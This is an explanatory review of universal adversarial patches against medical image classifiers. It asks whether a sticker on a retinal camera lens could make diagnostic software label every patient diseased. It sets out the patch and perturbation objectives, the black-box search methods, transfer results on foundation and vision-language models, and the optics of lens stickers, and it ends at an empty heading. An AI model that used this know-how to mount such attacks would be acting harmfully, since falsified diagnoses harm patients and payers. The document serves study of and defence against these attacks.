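# Universal adversarial patches on medical image capture devices: systematic mislabelling and its defences

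## The lens-patch scenario and how a medical image gets its label

An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to make an image-recognition program give a wrong answer whenever the pattern is in view. A universal patch works on almost any picture, so it has to be computed only once. *Adversarial Patch* (2017), by Tom Brown and colleagues, introduced the technique with patches that anyone could print and place in a scene. Even a small one made programs ignore everything else in the photograph. Four months later, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), by Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, suggested that an eye doctor might "affix a universal adversarial patch to the lens" of the camera that photographs the patients. An outside company's software would then classify every patient's picture as diseased, without anyone touching a file on the clinic's computers.

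The suggestion, a single sentence in a list of hypothetical cases, is set in the American insurance system. Finlayson and colleagues imagined a rule under which an insurer must pay for eye surgery whenever a program has confirmed diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. An insurer might then want mild cases to read as healthy, and an eye surgeon might want the reverse. The team tested adversarial patches with near-total success, but it pasted them into image files and did not put any on a camera. A year later, in his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Samuel Finlayson called attacks on imaging systems explicitly hypothetical and not very realistic yet, because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image-reading software for approvals.

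### From the retina to the insurer

A fundus camera flashes light through the pupil, and a lens focuses the light reflected by the retina onto a sensor. The camera sits in the clinic, within reach of staff, cleaners and service technicians, and takes little skill to use. *Valuable insights into general practice staff's experiences and perspectives* (2025), an interview study in twelve general practices in northern Denmark, describes a camera that staff operate by positioning the patient and pressing a START button. The camera sets its own zoom and flash and takes a 12-megapixel picture, which goes automatically to a cloud service for analysis. Staff who follow this routine probably have little occasion to study the lens or the image. The lens patch enters at the capture stage, which covers everything that happens before the device writes its first digital file.

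Once the camera has produced the first file, other people handle the image. It goes to a classifier, a program that gives the image a score and uses a threshold to turn that score into a label such as "disease" or "no disease". *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* (Diaz, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) describes this route in unusual detail for a trial at two community clinics in San Diego County. A research assistant enters a screening order in the electronic health record, which passes it to the server of EyeArt, a classifier made by the company Eyenuk. The operator opens the order in a program on a desktop computer, photographs the eyes with a Topcon camera and transmits the pictures. The software gives feedback on image quality during the session, and three failed attempts produce the result "ungradable". Otherwise the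 server sends its finding back to the health record. A positive finding triggers a referral to a retina specialist, which the clinic processes within 24 hours, and a prompt for the patient's own physician to review and approve the referral.

On this route the clinic can spoil the image but cannot touch the classifier. The company runs the classifier and receives only what the camera sends. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division for AEYE-DS, a competing product from the company where several of them work. A small program runs on the clinic's computer, and a server in a distant datacenter does the analysis. In the United States the classifier is also regulated as a separate product from the camera. The Food and Drug Administration's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists it as retinal diagnostic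 software, a prescription device.

The "third party" of the 2018 scenario already existed. The FDA had authorised the first classifier of this kind, IDx-DR, on 11 April 2018, four days before the date of the preprint. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) reported that clinics would upload retinal pictures to a cloud server and get back a recommendation either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in twelve months. Such systems are "autonomous", which according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) means that no physician reviews the images at the point of care. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use IDx-DR.

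Hospitals can also send images to the archive before the classifier. In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Screening for Patients With Diabetic Retinopathy and Age-Related Macular Degeneration* (2026), a trial protocol, fundus photographs go to the PACS, the hospital archive that stores and distributes medical images. A routing platform then forwards the eligible ones to the classifiers and returns the results to the health record. If someone alters a file between the archive and the classifier, the archive still holds a clean copy. A pattern on the lens, however, is in the photograph from the moment of capture, so it appears in every copy.

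The insurer, or payer, often never sees the image. It receives a claim built from diagnosis and procedure codes, which largely determine the payment. Diaz and colleagues list the codes that correspond to each screening result. For a patient with type 2 diabetes, a finding of more than mild but not vision-threatening disease corresponds to E11.339, moderate retinopathy without swelling of the central retina. That list is for research, and trial staff check diagnoses by hand, so a label does not directly produce a bill. Images may be starting to affect payment more directly, though. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a follow-up for a policy audience, reported that many insurers were beginning to ask for images and text as proof that a claim was valid.

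### Scores, thresholds and adversarial examples

A classifier labels an image x by computing a score f(x), say between 0 and 1, and comparing it with a threshold t. If f(x) ≥ t, the label is positive, meaning that the classifier reports disease, whether or not the patient has it. An image that scores 0.62 is labelled positive if t is 0.5 but negative if t is 0.7. The choice of threshold depends on whether missing a case or raising a false alarm is worse. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (2026), a study of a Korean product, uses a separate threshold for each disease, aimed at catching 99% of cases and fixed before the study began.

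The classifier's sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom it labels positive, and its specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it labels negative. The *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), which enrolled 900 people, found a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for IDx-DR. At those rates, the software would catch 872 of every 1,000 patients with more than mild retinopathy and wrongly flag 93 of every 1,000 without it. A lens patch that worked perfectly would raise sensitivity to 100% and cut specificity to zero. A clinic might be slow to see the harm, partly because the patch would cause no missed cases.

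An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier err. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a benign mole, which a classifier labelled benign with more than 99% confidence. They then changed every pixel by a tiny, calculated amount, and the classifier labelled the mole malignant with 100% confidence, though the two pictures looked the same to a human eye. Random noise of the same strength has almost no chance of causing this error.

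*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. Adding a change δ to an image x with true label y produces x̂ = x + δ. This new image is an adversarial example if the classifier's label for it differs from y and the distance between the two images, d(x, x̂), is at most a small limit ε. For a lens patch, the same δ must work for every patient, including those the attacker has never seen. However, the limit ε can be loosened or dropped, because the patch may be plainly visible as long as whoever sees it takes it for dirt or glare.

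Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. An engineer who took a copy of the classifier home from work could mount one. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can at most submit images and see the results. A doctor with a subscription is in roughly this position. Such an attacker can compute the pattern on another classifier and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

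Sources draw the boundary differently. Finlayson and colleagues computed patterns on a second network, trained independently but with the same architecture as the target, and called these tests black-box. Dong and colleagues classify them as "no-box" because the attack sent the target no queries. Under NIST's scheme, an attack is gray-box if the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. The doctor in the scenario might not even know a commercial product's architecture. Finlayson and colleagues expected this gap in knowledge to be small, reasoning that most successful medical classifiers of the time used one of a handful of standard designs and that makers would probably publish which one they used.

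### What stays unaltered

The 2018 sentence ends with the remark that the doctor would not have to alter the image within the IT system. This means only that nobody changes the file after capture. The pattern is in the picture from the start, and no clean original exists. A check that compares the file with a hash, a short code computed from it at capture, will therefore find a match. As long as the clinic keeps the files, somebody who compares a month's worth of pictures side by side may find the same mark in the same place in all of them. The patient's chart does change, because it gains a false finding and perhaps a referral, both through the ordinary channels.

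### The argument in five premises

For the scenario to work as described, all of the following must be true.

1. One fixed pattern can turn nearly every image positive. This asks for more than causing errors. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, used a single faint noise pattern to cut one model's accuracy on unseen tissue images to about 12%, but the wrong answers scattered over many classes. A lens patch has to produce the same wrong answer each time. It also has to get past the image-quality check, or the result will be "ungradable" instead of positive.

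2. Someone can realise the pattern on a device. A pattern that works as pixels must survive its passage through real optics. Finlayson and colleagues argued that medicine makes this easier than, say, road traffic does, because clinics photograph patients in standard positions with standard exposure. That is a reasonable argument, but they did not test it on a camera.

3. Staff do not notice. "Staff" here has to include the operator, whoever cleans and services the camera, and any specialist who later opens the picture. Much depends on the workflow. In the Korean study, images with a negative label get no human review, and an ophthalmologist reads every image with a positive one. A patch that forced positives would deliver each tampered picture to the person most likely to see something wrong with it.

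4. File-integrity checks pass. This follows almost directly from the order of events, since the pattern is there before the file is.

5. Someone gains, and someone acts on the labels. The second half is on solid ground, as the automatic referrals in San Diego show. The first half rests on incentives that Finlayson and colleagues inferred from billing fraud; by 2019 they knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack anywhere in health care.

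The premises must also all hold at the same time for the same device, and meeting one can make another harder to meet. A larger or darker patch may fool the classifier more reliably but also be easier to spot. Demonstrating each premise separately, with different patterns and equipment, would not show that the whole attack works.

### Neighbouring attacks

Other attacks that make a medical classifier mislabel images need different access and leave different traces. The most familiar is editing the image files. The attacker has to reach the images after capture, on the clinic's network or in the archive, and in the most common form of the attack computes new noise for each one. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) distinguishes this noise from edits that add signs of disease to a healthy image or remove them from a diseased one. Those edits also change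 a human reader's conclusion. The lens patch resembles the noise in this respect, since an ophthalmologist who looked past the mark would still see a healthy retina.

Poisoning happens earlier, while the classifier is being trained. NIST uses the term for attacks in which someone inserts or modifies training images, or tampers with the model itself. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned classifier behaves normally until a chosen pattern appears in an image. A mark on a lens could serve as that pattern, but the attacker would also need to have had access to the training data. The doctor in the 2018 scenario uses the classifier as the company ships it. The software in the San Diego trial does not retrain, so nothing the clinic sends can change how it reads the next patient's images.

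The simplest trick is to submit somebody else's picture. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that this can be caught because a retina is about as distinctive as a fingerprint. An insurer could compare each image with the patient's earlier ones, or search for duplicates among past submissions. A patched picture still shows the right patient's retina and should pass both checks if the patch leaves enough of it visible. Finlayson added in the FAQ that physicians might balk at sending a fake, yet feel comfortable rotating an image or choosing the most favourable of several shots. Gluing a computed pattern to a lens is much closer to sending a fake. For a borderline case, a doctor who can pick among several genuine photographs of the same eye has an easier way to influence the result, and one that would be far harder to prove.

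## How one fixed pattern can change the label of every image

Premise 1 requires one pattern that pushes nearly every healthy image over the threshold. A fixed pattern can do this because a classifier computes its score by adding a very large number of small contributions, and shifting them all in the same direction can change the total a lot. The following example uses a classifier simple enough to work out by hand.

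### A linear classifier

Take greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for medical classifiers. Each image is a list of 50,176 brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A linear classifier multiplies each value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

f(x) = w·x + b

The score here is a plain sum that can be negative, and the threshold is 0. Suppose that every weight is either 0.006 or −0.006, and that the scores of healthy images follow a normal distribution with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier then wrongly flags about one healthy image in 740.

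Suppose we brighten every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and darken every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. On the usual scale of 256 grey levels, this is a change of about five levels, which is hard to see. Each pixel's change raises the score by 0.006 × 0.02 = 0.00012, so all 50,176 pixels together add about 6. Healthy images now score around +3, and the classifier labels 99.9% of them positive. Diseased images already scored high, and their scores also rise by about 6.

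The attacker did not need to know anything about the image, because adding a pattern δ changes a linear score by w·δ for every image. Every perturbation of a linear classifier is therefore universal. A random pattern of the same strength does almost nothing. About half of its pixels raise the score and half lower it, so their effects mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of 0.00012 × √50,176, or about 0.03. Matching the signs to the weights makes the pattern 224 times as effective, and this advantage grows with the number of pixels. A good experiment includes a random pattern as a control to separate the effect of the calculation from the effect of disturbing the image.

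By the same sum, an attacker who can change only an eighth of the pixels must shift each of them by 0.16 instead of 0.02 to move the score by 6, which makes the pattern plainly visible. If the pattern moves one pixel to the side, its signs no longer line up with the weights, and its effect drops to that of random noise if neighbouring weights are unrelated.

Since every score rises by the same amount, diseased images still score above healthy ones. The AUC, the usual measure of this ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It would not change, even though the labels had become worthless.

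Real classifiers are deep neural networks, which are not linear, so the direction that raises the score fastest differs from one image to the next. A universal pattern can work only to the extent that these directions agree, and how far they agree has to be measured.

### Three optimisation problems

The easiest task for an attacker is to fool a classifier on a single known image. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, write it as

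x_adv = argmax ℓ(h(x′), y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here h(x′) is the classifier's output for the altered image x′, y is the true label, and the loss ℓ measures how far the output is from the truth. The condition limits the change in each pixel to ε. An attacker with white-box access works out whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the loss, makes a small change, and repeats. On classifiers for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images, the three strongest methods that Ma and colleagues tried cut accuracy below 0.5% with a change of a single grey level out of 255. Attacks on ordinary photographs often need a change of more than eight levels. Ma and colleagues attribute this difference mostly to using very large networks, designed for a thousand kinds of everyday object, on simple medical questions. Such networks are very sensitive to tiny changes in the input.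 These methods don't help someone who wants to tamper with a lens, though, because the noise depends on the image x.

A universal perturbation has to serve a whole set of images X at once. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, look for a single δ, no larger than a limit ξ, that makes the targeted success rate as high as possible:

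R_s = the share of images x in X for which C(x + δ) = y

C is the classifier's label and y is now the label the attacker wants. The algorithm starts from a blank pattern. It picks an image at random, computes a small change that would move the image toward the target label, and adds that change to the pattern. It then repeats these steps with the next image, keeping the total change within the limit. An untargeted version counts any change of label as a success, and its success rate is called the fooling rate.

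In Wang and colleagues' experiments on tissue images, noise computed separately for each image cut accuracy from 97.37% to zero on those images, but accuracy stayed at 95.00% when the team added the noise to new images. A single pattern for all images was slightly less effective on the images used to compute it, leaving 14.10% accuracy, but it worked just as well on new ones, leaving 12.27%. A lens patch also has to work on new images.

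A patch drops the limit on how much a pixel may change and limits the area instead. Finlayson and colleagues took over the objective from *Adversarial Patch*:

p̂ = argmax E[log P(ŷ | A(p, X, L, T))], over all patches p

The function A rotates and scales the patch p by a transformation T, then pastes it into an image X at a location L. P is the probability that the classifier then assigns to the target label ŷ, and E is the average over images, locations and transformations. The computer pastes the current patch into a randomly chosen picture at a random place and angle, measures how far the classifier is from the target label, adjusts the patch slightly and repeats with another picture. Over many rounds, details that help on one retina and hurt on the next cancel out, leaving a pattern that pushes the classifier toward the target almost regardless of the picture and placement.

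A pattern on a lens would stay in roughly the same place in every photograph, so it should need less averaging over positions. However, it would have to work when blurred, and the 2018 objective includes only rotation and scaling.

### The 2018 patch experiment

Finlayson and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks, a standard design, to detect three conditions: diabetic retinopathy of at least moderate severity in retinal photographs, pneumothorax (air in the space around the lung) in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. Each network had already been trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and the team trained it further on public medical images.

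The patches had a scale of 0.4. If that is the ratio of the patch's width to the image's, a round patch would cover about an eighth of the frame. The team tested white-box patches and black-box ones, which it computed on a second ResNet-50. As a control, it made "natural" patches from the real medical images that the classifier most confidently placed in the target class. This demanding control tests whether an attacker could do as well by pasting a convincing picture of disease into a healthy image.

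| Accuracy | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Natural-image patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Black-box adversarial patch | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| White-box adversarial patch | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The natural patches lowered accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points, and the computed ones eliminated nearly all of it. Under white-box patches, the classifiers' average confidence in their wrong answers was about 99%. On X-rays and skin images, black-box patches lowered accuracy more than black-box noise computed for each image, which left accuracy at 15.1% and 37.9% respectively. On retinal photographs, the noise lowered accuracy slightly more than the patch.

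However, these numbers do not quite measure the lens-patch scenario. A patch computed to produce the label "disease" should leave diseased images correctly labelled, so if it worked perfectly, accuracy would equal the share of diseased images in the test set. Getting accuracy near zero requires labelling healthy images positive and diseased ones negative, which with this objective takes two patches with opposite targets. The paper does not explicitly say that it used two, but it says that its per-image noise always targeted the incorrect answer, and the patches presumably followed the same rule.

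In the table's black-box test on retinas, 3.9% of all images kept their correct label. If at least half of the images were healthy, then at most 7.8% of the healthy ones kept theirs, and more than 92% were labelled positive. That is close to what premise 1 requires, but the test used a pattern pasted into a file and a target that closely resembled the attacker's own network.

### One faint pattern for a whole test set

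Hirano and colleagues measured the share of all images that receive one chosen label when a faint universal perturbation is added. They tested seven network designs and three kinds of image. The clearest case is pneumonia, for which the test set held 540 chest X-rays, half of them healthy. The perturbation was at most 2% as strong as an average image. With it, the networks labelled between 92.0% and 95.2% of all the X-rays as pneumonia. With a random pattern of the same strength, they labelled between 46.5% and 49.8% as pneumonia, about what an accurate classifier should give. Only half of the X-rays showed pneumonia, so the networks must have mislabelled at least 84% to 90% of the healthy ones.

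Results were similar on optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sections of the retina. The team targeted the label for abnormal new blood vessels, which was correct for a quarter of the images, and the networks assigned it to between 88.1% and 98.5% of all the images. The perturbation had to be three times as strong, relative to the image, as on X-rays. Five network designs labelled at least 90% of skin images as melanoma, but the two oldest, VGG16 and VGG19, did so for only 40.4% and 64.6%.

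On chest X-rays, one untargeted perturbation changed 81.7% of the labels given by Inception V3. To do this, it had to turn healthy images positive and sick ones negative. No single pattern could do that to a linear classifier, because it would move every image's score in the same direction. On VGG16, the fooling rate was only about 50% because one pattern sent most of the X-rays, healthy or sick, to "pneumonia", and about half already had that label. For a doctor who wants positive diagnoses, this attack is still more useful than the one on Inception V3. A similar pattern on VGG19 sent most of the images to "normal".

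These attacks all needed white-box access. *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (Koga and Takemoto, 2021) removed that requirement. Its method adds a randomly chosen ripple to the pattern and keeps it if this raises the classifier's confidence in the target label, summed over a set of images. Otherwise, it tries subtracting the ripple and keeps that change only if it raises the total. Patterns computed from 200 X-rays, and allowed twice the strength that Hirano and colleagues had used, made three networks label 91.8% to 97.6% of the remaining X-rays as pneumonia.

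The same search often failed when the goal was to make images look normal. On OCT images, its patterns did no better than random ones against any of the three networks, and on X-rays it fully succeeded only against VGG16. Koga and Takemoto attribute this to the limited information in the scores and perhaps to the mix of classes in the data. If this difference holds more widely, the eye surgeon in the 2018 paper, who wants positive diagnoses, has an easier task than the insurer, who wants negative ones.

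The term "black-box" still understates the attacker's access here, because the attacker sees the confidence score for every possible label and not just a recommendation to refer. The search can also require two million scored images, given 200 images, up to 5,000 rounds and up to two tries per round. Koga and Takemoto regard the number of queries as a minor problem, since the attacker computes the pattern once and can use it on any image afterwards. That is reasonable if the attacker has their own copy of the program, but two million submissions would be hard to explain on a service that expects an order and a patient for each picture.

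An attacker may also not need medical images. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) computed universal perturbations from 100,000 everyday photographs, though they still needed access to the target network's internals. Many of these patterns worked about as well as those made from medical images. Patterns aimed at the melanoma label made Inception V3 and ResNet-50 assign it to about 95% or more of images, but on VGG16 the share stayed at about 10%, no better than chance.

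The attack was also less effective when the target label was pneumonia, with 60.0% to 79.8% of X-rays given that label. The networks already labelled about 80% of the everyday photographs as pneumonia, so the algorithm had few images left to convert and hardly improved the pattern. Minagi and colleagues suggest that a better-balanced choice of photographs might fix this.

### Newer models

The networks in these experiments are now about a decade old, but universal patterns also work on newer, larger models. Much recent work in medical imaging builds on foundation models, which are large networks trained on very many unlabelled images and then reused for many tasks, often with only a small classifier on top. The 2026 study by Wang and colleagues is the most thorough test of a universal pattern on such models. The team computed one pattern on a pathology model called UNI2-h, using 900 tissue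 images and about 13 minutes of computing time. The same pattern cut the accuracy of two other foundation models, Virchow2 from 97.23% to 25.52% and Prov-GigaPath from 96.42% to 48.69%. Random noise of the same strength had a negligible effect.

The team, however, optimised the pattern to make the network's internal description of the altered image as different as possible from the original's, not to produce a particular label. When they used an objective based on labels instead, the pattern transferred noticeably less well to other models. An attacker who uses the method that transfers best therefore gives up control over which label results. In a test with only two possible labels, the pattern might still give most images the same one, but which one would be partly a matter of luck, as the results for VGG16 and VGG19 on the X-rays showed.

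Vision-language models take an image together with text and can, for example, answer written questions about the image. Wang and colleagues measured smaller effects on these models. For CONCH, a pathology model of this type, the transferred pattern lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 78.9% when a small classifier read the image features, and from 79.1% to 69.8% when the model matched images to written descriptions. The team also computed a pattern directly on the image-reading part of SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about whole tissue slides, and its overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. Wang and colleagues consider these results compelling evidence of danger. Accuracy did fall by almost 19 points on one question, whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, but the overall drop of five points is far from making the system give every patient the same diagnosis.

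Other recent attacks on medical vision-language models instead compute a new change for each image. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) includes a test on 100 chest X-rays in four diagnostic classes and counts any wrong diagnosis as a success. *When Background Matters* (2026) aims for a wrong but plausible diagnosis and confines the change to background regions, with an extra term in the objective that draws the model's attention there. Confining the change to the background is relevant to attacks on a lens, because a mark near the edge of the frame would leave the retina in full view. An attacker would first have to show that one fixed background pattern works on every patient's images.

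Work on general-purpose models gives some idea of how hard that step is. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) learns one image perturbation on a stand-in model for use on unseen ones, and pairs it with a fixed word substitution in the text. An attacker who can reach only the camera can change the image but not the text. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) covers attackers who see a model's final answer but no scores, which is roughly a clinic's position. It found universal patches much harder to achieve than patches for a single image, because the sensitive regions differ from picture to picture, and the attack needed more patches to compensate. Retinas vary far less than everyday scenes, so the added difficulty may well be smaller in an eye clinic. None of these 2026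 works reports a single pattern that makes a medical vision-language model label every image as diseased.

### What makes a pattern transfer

Whether a pattern computed on a stand-in also fools the company's classifier depends on what the two networks have in common. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* varied these shared features systematically, using noise computed separately for each image. Without an attack, the AUC on retinal photographs was 0.94 for target networks pretrained on ImageNet and 0.86 for those trained from scratch. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance, and 0 means every healthy image scores above every diseased one.

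| AUC under attack, retinal photographs | Same architecture | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks pretrained | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Both trained from scratch | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Only the stand-in pretrained | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Only the target pretrained | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Shared pretraining mattered more than shared architecture, probably because networks pretrained on the same everyday photographs keep some of what they learned and so draw similar boundaries between healthy and diseased. The same tendency was weaker for chest X-rays. For tissue samples, where pretraining had not improved accuracy, two pretrained networks of the same design had fewer weaknesses in common than two trained from scratch. Minagi and colleagues found that when they trained Inception V3 from scratch, patterns made from everyday photographs were much less effective on skin images and X-rays, but just as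 effective on OCT images.

Training images matter as well. When two networks of the same design were trained from scratch on the same retinal photographs, the attack reduced the AUC to 0.44. When the stand-in was trained on a separate set of equal size from the same collection, the AUC was 0.56, and with half as many images it was 0.75. According to the study, earlier work on medical attacks, including that of Finlayson and colleagues, had assumed identical training data. The black-box patches of 2018 thus benefited from shared pretraining, architecture and training images.

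Universal perturbations seem to be even more specific to the network they were computed on. Although all seven designs that Hirano and colleagues tested had been pretrained on ImageNet, patterns hardly transferred between them. An untargeted pattern computed on Inception V3 changed about 45% of the labels that other designs gave to skin images, but only about 10% for X-rays and 2% for OCT images. Targeted patterns did no better on other designs than no pattern. This result counts most against the lens-patch scenario, which needs a targeted pattern that works on an unknown network.

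That is hard to reconcile with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose pattern transferred even from transformers, the design behind most foundation models, to convolutional networks, the older type. On one set of tissue images, it cut the accuracy of a convolutional network called KimiaNet from 92.75% to 46.89%. The results probably differ partly because this pattern attacks the model's internal description of the image instead of aiming for a particular label. Wang and colleagues also noticed that the pattern contains dark specks resembling cell nuclei. Every pathology model relies on nuclei, so false ones disrupt them all. Retinal classifiers presumably all rely on small haemorrhages and similar spots. A pattern that exploited this might both transfer between models and push their output toward "disease", but none of these studies tried it.

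A commercial product may use its own architecture and private photographs but still start from ImageNet weights. The closest test in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* attacked a pretrained model that had learned from a small, separate set of retinal photographs, using a pretrained substitute with a different architecture to create the attack. The target's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. When neither model was pretrained, the attack had almost no effect, although that target's AUC was only 0.61 to begin with. Even the successful attack fitted its noise to each photograph separately, which a fixed mark on a lens cannot do.

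## Putting the pattern on a camera: optics and physical tests

The attacks described so far added a pattern to an image file, where the attacker controls every pixel. An attacker who sticks a film on a lens has far less control, because the lens turns each mark into a wide, faint blur. Researchers have nevertheless used lens stickers to cause mislabelling of ordinary objects and, to a limited extent, in medical apps. Nobody appears to have published a test on a retinal camera.

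### Why a mark on the lens becomes a blur

A camera lens collects light from each point of a scene across the full width of its aperture and focuses it on one point on the sensor. The light for any one pixel therefore crosses the front of the lens as a cone, perhaps several millimetres wide. A speck on the glass blocks a small part of that cone and of the overlapping cones for neighbouring pixels. Each of these pixels loses only a little light, so the picture shows a large, faint spot instead of a small, dark one.

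NASA Tech Briefs' *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (2008) shows how to calculate the spot that a speck on the lens leaves in the image. The spot takes the shape of the aperture, usually a circle, and its darkness is the share of the cone of light reaching a pixel that the speck blocks. If the cone is 5 mm wide at the front of the lens, a round speck 1 mm wide covers 1/25 of its cross-section and dims the pixel by 4%. A speck half as wide dims it by only 1%, but the spot stays about the same size. An attacker therefore can't get finer detail by printing smaller dots. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) found the same limit in practice in *Adversarial camera stickers*, where shrinking a dot below a certain size only made the spot more transparent.

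Blurring rules out most of the patterns in the previous section because they depend on pixel-by-pixel detail. A blurred pattern shifts thousands of neighbouring pixels in the same direction. Where a linear classifier gives those pixels both positive and negative weights, the effects mostly cancel. An attack can then exploit only the classifier's sensitivity, if any, to broad areas of light and colour.

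Coarse patterns do have one advantage, which is that resizing should weaken them less than fine ones. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that resizing a picture mixes neighbouring colours, which smooths away fine patterns and weakens the attack. A classifier's software typically shrinks a photograph of several megapixels to a few hundred pixels across, which should leave a wide blur almost unchanged.

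The scene also survives underneath. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, model a photograph taken through a dirty lens as

I = I₀·a + c·b

where I₀ is the clean picture, a is the fraction of light that gets past the dirt at each pixel, b is how strongly the dirt scatters stray light there, and c is the total light falling on the lens. As long as a is above zero, the edges and fine detail of I₀ remain in the picture, with less contrast. An ophthalmologist could thus still examine a retina photographed through a sticker. The second term may matter more in an eye clinic than outdoors. A fundus camera usually sends its flash out through the same front lens that collects the returning light, so a mark there would probably throw some of the flash straight back as haze.

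### The blending formula

Li and colleagues simplified the optics into a formula that mixes the picture with the colour of a dot:

x′ = (1 − α)·x + α·γ

Here x is the pixel's original brightness, γ is the brightness of the dot, and α is the dot's opacity at that pixel. For example, a pixel with brightness 0.6 under a dot with brightness 0.1 and opacity 0.2 has a new brightness of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.5. For a colour image, the same formula applies separately to red, green and blue.

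The opacity is highest at the centre of the dot and fades outwards:

α = α_max · exp(−d^β)

where d is the squared distance from the centre divided by the squared radius of the dot, and β sets how abruptly the edge falls off. At a distance of one radius, d is 1 and the opacity is down to 37% of its maximum. For a sticker with several dots, the computer applies the formula once for each.

The universal perturbations of the previous section add the same δ to every image, whereas a dot changes a pixel by α(γ − x), which depends on the pixel's original value x. The dot in the example lowers a bright pixel from 0.9 to 0.74 but leaves a dark one at 0.1 unchanged. Even a linear classifier's score would therefore shift by a different amount for each patient. These differences should be small because retinal photographs resemble one another in brightness and layout, but the score would still shift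 differently for a pale retina than for a dark one.

### The 2019 camera sticker

Li and colleagues used the formula to attack a ResNet-50 that recognises everyday objects, with full access to the network. They first photographed real dots through the camera to learn what a sticker could produce, then restricted the computer's search to positions and colours within that range. This restriction weakened the attack. An unrestricted search found a pattern that made the network label 83% of street signs as projectors, but the pattern was too opaque and needed colours that a printer can't reproduce on clear film. Under the restriction, six simulated dots produced the intended wrong label for 31% of photographs, averaged over 50 pairs of objects and target labels, and reduced accuracy from 74% to 42%.

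The team then put real six-dot stickers on a camera and filmed three objects from varying angles and distances, collecting 1,000 frames for each of five stickers.

| Object filmed | Target label | Frames given the target label | Frames labelled correctly | Frames given another label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 548 | 271 | 181 |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 522 | 320 | 158 |
| Stop sign | Guitar pick | 605 | 194 | 201 |
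| Stop sign | Envelope | 525 | 222 | 253 |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 427 | 330 | 243 |

On average, the network gave the target label to just over half of the frames. The 49.6% figure in the paper's abstract comes instead from a simulation with ten dots on photographs of keyboards. The simulated rate was 27.9% with one dot and was still rising at ten. Li and colleagues limited the physical stickers to six dots to keep the marks hard to notice.

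Li and colleagues report no video without a sticker. The network recognised only 85% of keyboards and 64% of street signs in clean photographs, so it would presumably have got some of these frames wrong anyway. But, as they also argue, it is very unlikely to have chosen "guitar pick" out of 1,000 possible labels in 605 frames by accident. The sample is a greater weakness, because a thousand frames of one mug provide much less evidence than photographs of a thousand mugs. The keyboard sticker may have done better on film than in simulation because the keyboards varied only in the simulation.

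Each sticker was designed for one kind of object. This is less of a restriction for a clinical classifier with two labels, because healthy images are the only ones a lens patch needs to change from negative to positive. However, the patch must also keep diseased images positive, a requirement that did not apply to the 2019 stickers.

Later work has extended the idea but has not brought it closer to medicine. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) describes translucent patches on the lens that attack object detectors (programs that locate things in a picture) without access to the detectors' internals. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sticker with small scratches on the lens or its cover. When light from a headlight or a strong reflection hits a scratch, it creates a streak in the picture. These streaks made software that estimates distance from a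 driving camera place cars up to 32% too near or 36% too far. The scratches have little effect without a bright, compact light source. Glints on wet tissue might provide one in front of an endoscope, but the study covers only driving.

### Eleven networks and a simulated sticker

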